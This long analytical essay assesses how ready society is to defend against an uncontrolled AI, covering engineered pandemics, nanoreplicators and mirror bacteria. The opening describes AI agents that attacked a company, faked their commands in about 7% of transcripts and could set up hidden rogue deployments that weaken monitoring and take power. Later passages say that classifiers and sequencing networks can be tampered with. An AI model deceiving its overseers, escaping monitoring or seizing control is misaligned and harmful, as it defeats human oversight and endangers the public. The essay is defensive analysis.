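In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, describes a slower way for AI agents to seize power. Cotra thinks that within six months of August 2026, agents will probably be able to set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. These copies could weaken the company's monitoring, bring newer models into the group, and gain control as the company handed them more of its work. Once governments and armies also depended on those models, the group might be able to seize power. The six-month estimate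 applies only to setting up the rogue deployment. A reader replied that most of the ways to then seize power, such as advanced nanotechnology or a robot coup, would not exist in six months.

The July agents were impatient. They caused an outage on OpenAI's network before the main attack began, and Cotra says they made little effort to hide from people. But about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked commands, in which an agent pretended to run one command while running another. A plot lasting years would also require every copy to keep quiet, and the refusal of some agents to join in July suggests this could be hard.

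Suppose a defence will take three years to finish. An AI that attacks after six months meets no defence, but it is weak, people may be able to shut it down, and they learn from the attempt. If the AI waits four years, the defence is ready a year before the attack, but the AI may have helped design it. The extra time therefore helps most with protections that are hard to corrupt from inside, such as a warehouse full of masks, and least with software that the AI maintains.

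For some attacks, a patient AI must first gain people's trust or control of factories. People can delay the date when it could carry out such an attack by not giving it these things.

### A range for each requirement

The ranges below start from December 2026. The early ends for skill and computing power come from Amodei and Cotra. The late ends for both are guesses that allow for the weak results on real work and the cost of running agents. Both ends of the range for physical means are also guesses.

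| Requirement | Measured or observed in 2026 | Still missing | When it might arrive (guessed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Hundreds of agents broke into one company | A lasting hold on systems that whole countries need | 3 months to 3 years |
| Computing power and money | Hundreds of agents ran for days at their developer's expense | Hidden or self-funded agents that last for months | 3 months to 4 years |
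| Physical means, with human help | No reliable measurement | People who will do laboratory or other hands-on work for the AI | Now to 3 years |
| Physical means, without people | Robots do some factory tasks | Machines that can keep the AI running alone | 4 to 20 years |
| A reason to attack now | Agents attacked outsiders for a test score | An aim that harming people would serve | The next model to never |

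An attack becomes possible only once the last of its requirements is met. On these guesses, a very large attack through software alone could become possible in early 2027, while an AI could not outlive humanity before about the end of 2030. An AI reckless enough to attack without a plan for its own survival would not need to wait until then.

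## Defences against engineered pandemics

Causing a pandemic takes less machinery than most of the attacks on the 2022 list, because infected people spread the disease. An uncontrolled AI would still need people to do the laboratory work, but it would not need robots.

Defenders can try to stop anyone from making a dangerous pathogen, notice quickly when one is spreading, slow it down, and protect the people it reaches. Most of the tools exist, but very few are in place at a large enough scale to matter.

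### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who want a specific DNA sequence usually order it from a company. Companies that screen orders compare each one with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack, who runs a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

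The most detailed plan for screening DNA orders is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank IFP. It considers more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows who the customer is and which DNA they want. Only about 200 companies make gene-length pieces of DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

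Companies have voluntarily screened orders for about two decades, but investigators posing as customers have repeatedly found gaps. IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

The 80% target comes from a model of an attacker who picks a supplier, may be caught, and may try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50 or 60%. The case for stopping short of 100% depends on deterrence. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. Gammack is more worried and thinks one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

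IFP may well be right about human attackers, but Gammack's worry looks more serious with an uncontrolled AI, which can't be imprisoned. Suppose suppliers met both targets and so stopped a randomly placed dangerous order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If a failed order had no consequences and each attempt were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 81% of the time. Screening would therefore have to lead quickly to an investigation that finds the human customer, which could seriously set back an AI that relied on a few human helpers.

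Companies that sell synthetic DNA can afford to screen their customers. A study that IFP cites put the cost of checking a customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. British analysts estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by making a very expensive pandemic slightly less likely.

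On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the non-profit NTI, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous policy let companies vouch for their own screening, but government testers will now check whether it works. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

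The policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block unauthorised jobs, but the policy does not cover machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this problem. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but was unsure whether the responsible agency would get the money to carry it out.

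Two bills in Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would also require screening, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. EU governments agreed on their position in June 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms*. Foreign suppliers may start screening before their own laws require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that suppliers abroad could adopt screening in order to sell to American customers, and IFP knows of a German company that upgraded its screening for this reason.

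Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques, and that many screening systems may need updates to cope with AI agents. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They work at Sentinel Bio, a funder that has campaigned for screening for years, though they say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped working.

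### Safeguards in AI models

AI companies train their models to refuse help with biological weapons. Some also run *classifiers*, separate programs that check what a model writes and block anything dangerous. Amodei wrote in an essay, reported on by Observer, that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Companies can add such safeguards in months. Bengio and colleagues record that several did so in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

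The safeguards of that period were weak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little biology experience attempted difficult computer-based problems with or without access to AI models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Developers have since improved their classifiers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal training.

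The same study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, the novices with AI outscored the experts.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025. Their tasks stood in for the main stages of building a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, the AI group tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible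 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Other evidence fits the same pattern. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of past trials, in which the 2024 studies showed no significant benefit and some later ones that involved no laboratory work showed clear gains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of whether novices planned better with a new model, Beam, than with a rival, Kimi K3, and concludes that neither gave material help. But the trial was too small to reach statistical significance and had one extreme result, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

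The laboratory trial is the most reassuring of these studies, but the AI models it used are now about a year and a half old. IFP, whose authors helped fund the trial, would bet that it is the last of its kind to find no effect. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and urges companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

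All of these studies concern a person who wants to do harm and asks an AI for help. An uncontrolled AI would instead be looking for a person to do its laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help, so a study of novices may understate the AI's knowledge. The AI could also choose skilled helpers over novices, perhaps people who thought they were doing ordinary contract research. But it would still depend on other people to turn knowledge into physical work, which is where the participants in the laboratory trial got stuck.

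Safeguards such as refusals and classifiers mostly protect against human criminals and do little against a misaligned AI. Such an AI has no reason to refuse its own requests, and a classifier can stop it only while the AI runs on a company's servers and has not tampered with the classifier.

### Noticing an outbreak

Health authorities usually learn about a new disease after people fall ill, see a doctor and get a diagnosis. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity* compares the alternative, a network that samples wastewater and air, to smoke detectors. The most common laboratory test, PCR, copies a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it can't find a virus that nobody has seen before. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software then looks for anything new, growing or suspicious.

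Detecting an outbreak earlier gives more time to respond. Suppose infections in a city double every four days. A programme that can detect an infection once one person in a thousand has it will raise the alarm about 13 days before a programme that needs one person in a hundred. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a US scheme that tested volunteers arriving at airports found one Omicron sublineage 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. However, the scheme was already testing for the virus that causes Covid-19, and an unknown virus is harder to detect.

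Most wastewater programmes still test for a list of known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample costs more, because viruses that infect people make up a tiny fraction of it and laboratories have to read a lot to find them. Cities that already collect samples could probably begin doing this within a year. There are already plenty of plans for something larger. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* includes earlier warning systems among its five pillars, and Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed using AI to detect outbreaks.

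Officials also have to act on an alarm. If they receive a report of an unfamiliar sequence but there are no sick patients, they may reasonably want more evidence before they close an airport. A few days' delay would use up much of the time that the sequencing had gained.

### Cleaner air and masks

Many of the most contagious diseases spread through the air. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters remove particles from indoor air, and *far-ultraviolet* lamps kill airborne microbes with light that barely penetrates skin. All three can work before anyone has identified the disease or knows that it is spreading.

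In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne virus is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. Cutting the concentration fourfold in a room with 1.5 air changes an hour therefore requires about six changes an hour. Far-ultraviolet light can achieve much larger reductions under test conditions. In 2022, British and American researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour.

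Results in occupied buildings are far more modest. A trial of ultraviolet air-cleaning units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer. Residents may have infected each other in bedrooms without units, or at close range, before the units could clean the air between them.

Cleaner air also helps less against a very contagious disease. In a standard model, someone who breathes in an average of *d* infectious doses has a 1 − e^(−d) chance of infection. Cutting the dose from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the chance from 33% to just under 10%, close to a fourfold reduction, but cutting it from 4 to 1 lowers the chance only from 98% to 63%.

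A portable air filter costs a few hundred dollars. If a country had three million classrooms and put two $300 units in each, the bill would be $1.8 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. That is cheap compared with a pandemic, but a national programme would also have to cover offices, shops, buses, hospitals and homes, and it would probably take several years even if the money were available. American engineers published a standard for infection control in buildings in 2023, but few building owners have to follow it.

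Masks are faster to deploy if they are already stockpiled. An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of test particles, but it protects people only if it fits and they wear it. The largest randomised trial of community masking, in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic, raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Most of those masks were surgical or cloth, so good respirators should do better, particularly if people know the disease is lethal.

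Huie, in a rough personal estimate, puts an N95 at about $2 and a powered hood that blows filtered air over the face at $2,300, and expects manufacturing capacity to be the bottleneck. Protecting 50 million essential workers for six months with one disposable N95 a day would take nine billion masks and cost about $18 billion. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters could do the same job for perhaps $30 each, or $1.5 billion in total. Factories could make 50 million respirators in a year or two if somebody ordered them now, but not in the few weeks after an alarm.

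### Tests, vaccines and drugs

Once scientists have a new pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a test for it quickly. A German laboratory did so for Covid-19 within days in January 2020, but the United States lost weeks because its first test kits contained a faulty component. Tests slow an outbreak only if people can get them, trust the result and afford to stay at home.

Vaccines followed a similar course. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after it had the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Regulators first authorised an mRNA vaccine almost eleven months later, in December 2020. That was extraordinarily fast, but low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP.

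AI could shorten some of the other stages by choosing trial sites, drafting documents for regulators or improving a factory's yield. But it can't make a human immune system respond sooner, and researchers have to wait until enough people in a trial have been exposed to the disease to see whether the vaccine works. Manufacturers need raw materials, equipment, glass vials and trained staff. A standard sterility test takes 14 days because technicians have to wait to see whether anything grows. The doses then have to be delivered, in some cases frozen, and some people may refuse them. Poor countries also need to get a share of the supply, which is one of the aims of the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

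Governments and companies have adopted a target of 100 days from recognising a threat to having a vaccine ready for emergency use. Even that may be too slow to end a pandemic unless other measures slow its spread first. If infections doubled every four days, 100 days would allow 25 doublings, enough for one case to become more than 30 million. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to three weeks, 1,000 cases would grow to only about 27,000 in the same period.

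Drugs have the same problem, although AI has made progress with the early stages of development. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, which used to require specialised software. GPT-6.2 was given the structures of five human proteins linked with cancer, immune disease and other conditions, and designed small proteins to attach to them. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). When the model redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 70% of the new versions still worked.

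If 11% of designs bind, testing 40 independent designs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that does, and few laboratories would find that many tests burdensome. However, success varied widely between targets, with 18 successful designs for one and only one for another. Specialised models also wrote the sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in the journal Nature. OpenAI points to two successful sequences for the same new shape that differ at 44 positions.

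A protein that binds to the pathogen needs much more work before it becomes a drug. It has to block the pathogen inside a living body without harming the patient, and then a factory has to make it by the tonne. The result shows that defenders may soon have a promising molecule within days of finding a new virus, but not that they would have a treatment much sooner.

The same progress may help attackers. OpenAI reported in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Better procedures save time for anyone who uses them, but only defenders also have to run clinical trials.

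### Buterin's arithmetic

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the most optimistic case for stopping an engineered disease. The case concerns the *reproduction number*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. The usual estimate for measles, among people with no immunity, is 12 to 18.

Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Telling people within hours that they are infected, so they can quarantine, could cut it by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. The reproduction number of a disease as contagious as measles would then fall from 15 to 0.83 (15 ÷ 18), and the disease would die out.

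Buterin presents the three factors as guesses about what technology could do. The calculation also assumes that every layer of defence affects all transmission. If each affected only half, then with better air, half of transmission would continue as before and the other half would fall to a quarter of its original level. That would leave 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original transmission, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. In the same way, the factor for early warning would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the factor for stronger immunity from 1.5 to 1.2. The combined factor would be 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.2, or about 2.9. This would lower the reproduction number from 15 to about 5.2, and the disease would still spread explosively.

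Both versions assume that the layers act independently, so in the half-coverage version a place with clean air is no more likely than any other to have people with early-warning tests. But rich cities would probably get all three layers and poor ones none. If all three layers covered the same half of transmission, the other half would continue unchanged, and the reproduction number would be about 7.9.

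The coverage needed depends heavily on how contagious the disease is. If Buterin's factors are right and the layers work independently, each layer must reach about 97% of transmission to stop a disease with a reproduction number of 15, but only 52% if the number is 3, roughly that of the original Covid-19 virus. A programme that reaches only half the country's buildings might therefore nearly stop the less contagious disease but barely slow the other, and an attacker could choose which to use.

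Partial coverage still delays the spread somewhat. If each round of infection takes five days, a single case grows to a million new cases per round in about 26 days at a reproduction number of 15, and in about 42 days at 5.2. The extra 16 days are enough to hand out respirators that are already in warehouses, but far too few to make a vaccine.

### Several diseases at once, or one that nobody notices

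In *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was answering, an AI releases a dozen diseases in major cities. They spread quietly and turn deadly only after almost everyone carries them. This is a hard test for defences because it combines two problems.

Releasing many diseases at once overwhelms defences that work on one disease at a time. Twelve diseases could require twelve vaccines, each with its own trials, and making them all in separate doses at the same factories would take about twelve times as long as making one. Hospitals could not borrow staff from unaffected cities. But filters, ultraviolet lamps and respirators work about as well against twelve airborne diseases as against one, though they do nothing about diseases that spread through water, food or insects.

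A larger attack also gives defenders more chances to notice it. The AI would have to place more orders, involve more helpers and keep all twelve pathogens hidden from sequencing. Finding one would put the world on alert, even if the other eleven remained undetected.

Defences that depend on noticing sick patients fail against a disease that causes no symptoms for months, because nobody knows to put on a mask, take a test or start work on a vaccine. That leaves only defences that are always on, namely clean air and routine sequencing. With Buterin's fourfold reduction and complete coverage, clean air alone lowers a reproduction number of 3 to 0.75. It would need to cover about 89% of transmission to bring the number below 1. If the reproduction number is 15, even complete coverage only lowers it to 3.75.

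A quiet, highly contagious disease therefore gets through unless sequencing catches it. Buterin thinks that, with enough real-time sequencing, such a disease would be very unlikely to reach the whole world unseen. That seems right if sequencing is widespread and nobody has tampered with the software that reads the results. Buterin similarly says his whole argument depends on the AI not having hacked everyone's defences, not controlling the local authorities that run them, and not having persuaded people that they needn't bother. A global network of sequencing machines that report to a central computer is a much better target for hacking than a filter with a fan and no internet connection, which is hard to hack.

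### Whether biology favours the attacker

Pessimists argue that an attacker can choose its disease and work in secret for as long as it likes, while defenders who rely on vaccines can start only once they discover the threat. IFP expects vaccines, antibodies and protective equipment to take years to develop and deploy, even with AI-accelerated research, and values DNA screening mainly because it gives defenders more time to prepare these.

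Buterin proposes relying on different defences, such as clean air, which works against whichever airborne disease an attacker picks and so comes closer than vaccines to the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe described. An attacker might still make a disease more contagious or choose one that does not spread by air, but it would have fewer options. Buterin does not discuss mirror bacteria, which pose a different problem.

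Attackers still have the advantage in biology. Passive protection could probably reverse this for airborne diseases, but only at a level of coverage that no country is close to reaching. The effects measured in real buildings so far are a small fraction of Buterin's fourfold factor.

Buterin also argues that the defence need not be completely effective, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. That risk should deter a patient AI with something to lose much more than one that expects its developers to replace it next month.

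The defences needed also depend on the level of harm to be prevented. Preventing millions of deaths requires a reproduction number below 1 almost everywhere. Preventing societal collapse may only require keeping the people who run power stations, water works, farms and hospitals alive and willing to go to work, which good respirators could largely achieve. Preventing extinction requires still less, because some people live on remote islands or could shut themselves away with filtered air and stored food. These people might survive the disease but still be in danger if the AI could harm them in another way.

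### Signs that the defence is ready

Governments can check most of these defences without waiting for an attack. The screening thresholds below are IFP's, and governments and companies have adopted the 100-day target. The other thresholds and targets are suggestions.

| Defence | Sign that it is ready | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Over 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% catch dangerous orders in realistic tests | US policy covers only federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027; EU law still under negotiation |
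| AI safeguards | Skilled testers with plenty of time cannot get dangerous help, even from open-weight models | Most participants in a study of 2025 models had little difficulty; users can strip safeguards from open-weight models |
| Detection | Most large cities and airports find a harmless, unannounced test sequence within days | Most wastewater programmes look for known pathogens |
| Indoor air | Most shared rooms have several times today's supply of clean air, and trials show a large fall in infections | Few buildings; about 12% fewer infections in the more favourable analysis of a care-home trial |
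| Masks | Every essential worker has a reusable respirator that fits | Stockpiles mainly serve health workers |
| Tests, vaccines and drugs | A rehearsal gets a new vaccine from sequence to emergency use in 100 days, with factories ready to supply everyone | Nearly eleven months for Covid-19, and over two years to cover poor countries |

Screening is the only one of these defences with a legal deadline, but an AI might plausibly find people to do its laboratory work before the 2030 target. Respirators for essential workers could be ready sooner than anything else that protects people after a release, because they already exist and can be bought before the disease is known. A government that ordered them in early 2027 could have them in place by the end of 2028.

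## Defences against nanotechnology and mirror bacteria

The first item on the 2022 list is nanobots, machines about the size of a bacterium or smaller that would be built atom by atom. Nobody has built one. The kind people fear could feed on ordinary matter and copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

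The 2022 reply treated nanobots as the one attack that could be fatal even if every other defence held, but did not explain why. One likely reason is that people on a remote island might escape a plague, but could not survive replicators that ate the plants and soil they depend on for food. Another is that an AI could use nanobots to build its own factories and power stations, and would then no longer need people. The earlier guess that no AI could outlive humanity before about the end of 2030 assumes that the AI would have only ordinary robots.

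### Active shields

Drexler proposed an *active shield*, a defence also made of tiny machines and spread through the environment. The machines would work somewhat like white blood cells, finding dangerous replicators and destroying them before they multiplied.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe a version in which the machines also watch each other and take physical action against any that malfunction. To protect privacy, the machines would report to people only observations that met criteria agreed in advance. Everyone could inspect the design, and all countries would switch the shield on at the same moment so that none could use it against the others.

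A shield would have to be in place before anyone had seen the replicators it was meant to stop. Vaccine makers can start from a sample of the pathogen, but replicators might do most of their damage within days of the first sample. The shield's designers would therefore have to guess what the replicators would be like, and they could test the shield properly only by building something similar.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought a shield against dangerous nanomachines might be as harmful as the nanomachines themselves, because a faulty shield could attack living things much as an overactive immune system attacks the body. He later said that a shield "appears to be so outlandishly dangerous" that nobody would try to deploy it (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). This objection is stronger if the threat is an uncontrolled AI, which would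 have a strong reason to hijack a worldwide force of obedient nanomachines. Vitalik Buterin has a similar worry about any top-down defence, and would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every attacker.

Peterson and her co-authors add that people who know enough to design a shield probably also know enough to design the weapon. Whichever country is ready first may strike because it fears that a rival is about to, even if neither wants a war. They see no simple answer to this.

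### How much warning people would get

Robert Freitas (2000) made the first detailed estimate of how fast replicators could consume the living world, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He assumed that the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one machine would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

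In practice, machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take weeks to cover the planet, although an attacker could release them in thousands of places. The need to collect scarce elements might also slow some designs considerably.

Freitas relied most on the limit set by heat. By his estimate, turning living matter into machinery would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The world has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting it all would release roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. If the planet were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space. At that rate, the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months, to escape. Faster replicators would heat the planet more, which would make them easier to notice.

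Freitas therefore recommended that satellites continuously watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted a long research programme on countermeasures, and eventually direct sampling of land, sea and air. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that can forage and copy themselves without supervision, though computer simulations of them could continue.

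The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had argued that very efficient machinery might release only a thousandth as much energy, so the replicators could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and expected early machines to be little more efficient than the enzymes in living cells. This seems a sensible guess about machines designed by human engineers, but it is less reassuring if the designer is an AI much better than they are.

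Freitas also considered solar-powered replicators that float in the air and feed on carbon dioxide. In theory, one such machine could multiply within two days into a layer thick enough to block most sunlight. Instruments that measure sunlight would first detect the layer about three and a half hours before it became that thick. More sensitive dust monitors might extend the warning to about 14 hours. As a defence, Freitas proposed a fleet of machines that do not copy themselves. They would be released from a million sites, roughly one per town, and sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about a day. The replicators would multiply much more slowly once they were shading each other, so the fleet could catch up, but only if people had built it beforehand.

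A deliberate attack would be harder still to stop. The replicators could multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and turn to destruction. During the quiet phase, defenders would have an advantage, because breaking a machine is easier than building one and their own machines would not need to hide or reproduce. Once the destruction began, only defences already stockpiled would help. Freitas calculated that checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring machines, with a total volume of around 1,000 cubic metres. They would need about 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large power stations. The world could supply that much power, but it would have to agree to put machines inside every plant and animal.

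*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, an online reply from May 2000, points out that replicators might not be the first danger from nanotechnology. Countries with the technology could build better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons long before anyone tried to destroy the biosphere with replicators, and even a perfect shield against replicators would not protect people from those weapons.

### Whether such machines are possible

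The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001, he argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need more "fingers" than could fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they were wanted.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their main exchange of letters. In it, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) show that this can be done without controlling each atom separately.

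Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but the enzymes we know need water. A machine that relied on them could make little besides the materials of living things, and certainly not steel or silicon crystals. Smalley wanted to know whether Drexler had a way to do equally subtle chemistry without water.

Drexler answered that his design was a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and used no enzymes. He argued that controlling the position of the molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that this method could probably make very few products reliably.

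Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled the matter. Smalley gave good reasons for doubt but didn't prove that every design must fail, and Drexler offered calculations but no working machine. According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version. This is weaker evidence for his version than it sounds, because a design can survive criticism indefinitely if nobody tries to build it.

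Later critics focused on other problems. The physicist Richard Jones argued that rigid miniature machinery is badly suited to a scale at which surfaces stick together and heat keeps everything shaking. Cells have soft parts that make use of this motion. Another objection is that bacteria already copy themselves, yet billions of years of evolution have not produced one that eats everything. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, but only in the right conditions and on a limited diet. A replicator that could digest all living things would have to outperform all bacteria at once.

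In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate atomically precise manufacturing might become. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether it was feasible.

Even if free-living replicators are possible, people have little reason to make them. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports Drexler's later view that molecular factories do not need self-replicating machines. According to Freitas and Merkle's analysis, a runaway replicator would have to move about, protect itself, carry its own instructions, digest raw materials and build copies, all in one tiny package. The working parts of a factory would be useless once unplugged, so nobody is likely to create grey goo by accident. This offers little protection against an AI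 that builds replicators deliberately, and it means that people are unlikely to gain experience with a mild version first.

### What AI has designed so far

By late 2026, AI was useful for designing molecules that work in water. For example, GPT-6.2 designed proteins, some of which attached to their targets in laboratory tests. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked.

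Drexler suggested in 2003 that engineers might start with molecules like these and use them to build machinery they could control more precisely. On that view, better protein design is progress towards molecular manufacturing. But a protein that attaches to a target does not build anything, and the new viruses still need living bacteria to copy them. No laboratory has reported a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone a machine that can feed and copy itself outdoors.

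The next steps may also be harder for AI. Models that predict and design proteins were trained on a large collection of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. There is no similar collection for the dry, rigid parts in Drexler's designs, because hardly anyone has made them. An AI could run simulations, but it would eventually need experiments to check the results.

### Could the same world build the shield?

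Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* argues against assuming that only the attacker will have miraculous technology. If the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. This argument does not necessarily extend to nanobots, since a world able to build them might still be unable to build a shield against them.

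The argument is much weaker when extended from disease to nanotechnology and mirror bacteria. Lamps and filters are familiar products that do little harm if they break. A shield would use technology as new as the attack, and people would have to trust it with the whole biosphere.

Timing is the other difficulty. Drexler calculated that a molecular factory might make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. If both sides had factories that doubled this quickly, a six-hour lead would amount to nearly 22 doublings, a factor of about three million. Heat and shortages of materials would eventually slow the leader, but perhaps not before it had done what it wanted. In that case, defenders who got the same technology the next morning would not have time to build a shield with it.

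Defenders would need time to prepare before the AI could attack. Peterson and colleagues expect people to be able to simulate nanomachines well before they can build them, which would let defenders design a shield early. But they also doubt that people would use this time well, and an uncontrolled AI could run its own simulations. Defences would therefore be ready in time only if trustworthy AI reaches the technology first, or nearly first, and governments have agreed beforehand to deploy what it designs.

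### Mirror bacteria

If Smalley was right that precise chemistry needs water, the most dangerous artificial replicator would probably resemble a living cell. The closest case that scientists have studied seriously is a *mirror bacterium*.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. No such organism exists, and evolution is very unlikely to produce one from ordinary life, because nearly every molecule would have to change at once.

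In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to make mirror cells. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had since given up that work.

Their main concern was that the immune system might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria. Many of its sensors recognise molecules by shape, and might not respond to mirror-image ones. Immune cells also cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which is an important step in producing strong antibodies. The enzymes that do the cutting fit ordinary proteins and work poorly on mirror ones. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the blood without provoking much of an immune response, even if it had no special ability to cause disease.

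Mirror bacteria's mirror-image molecules could also protect them outdoors. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Plants and animals could be vulnerable as well as people, so an outbreak might spread through many species and persist in soil and water.

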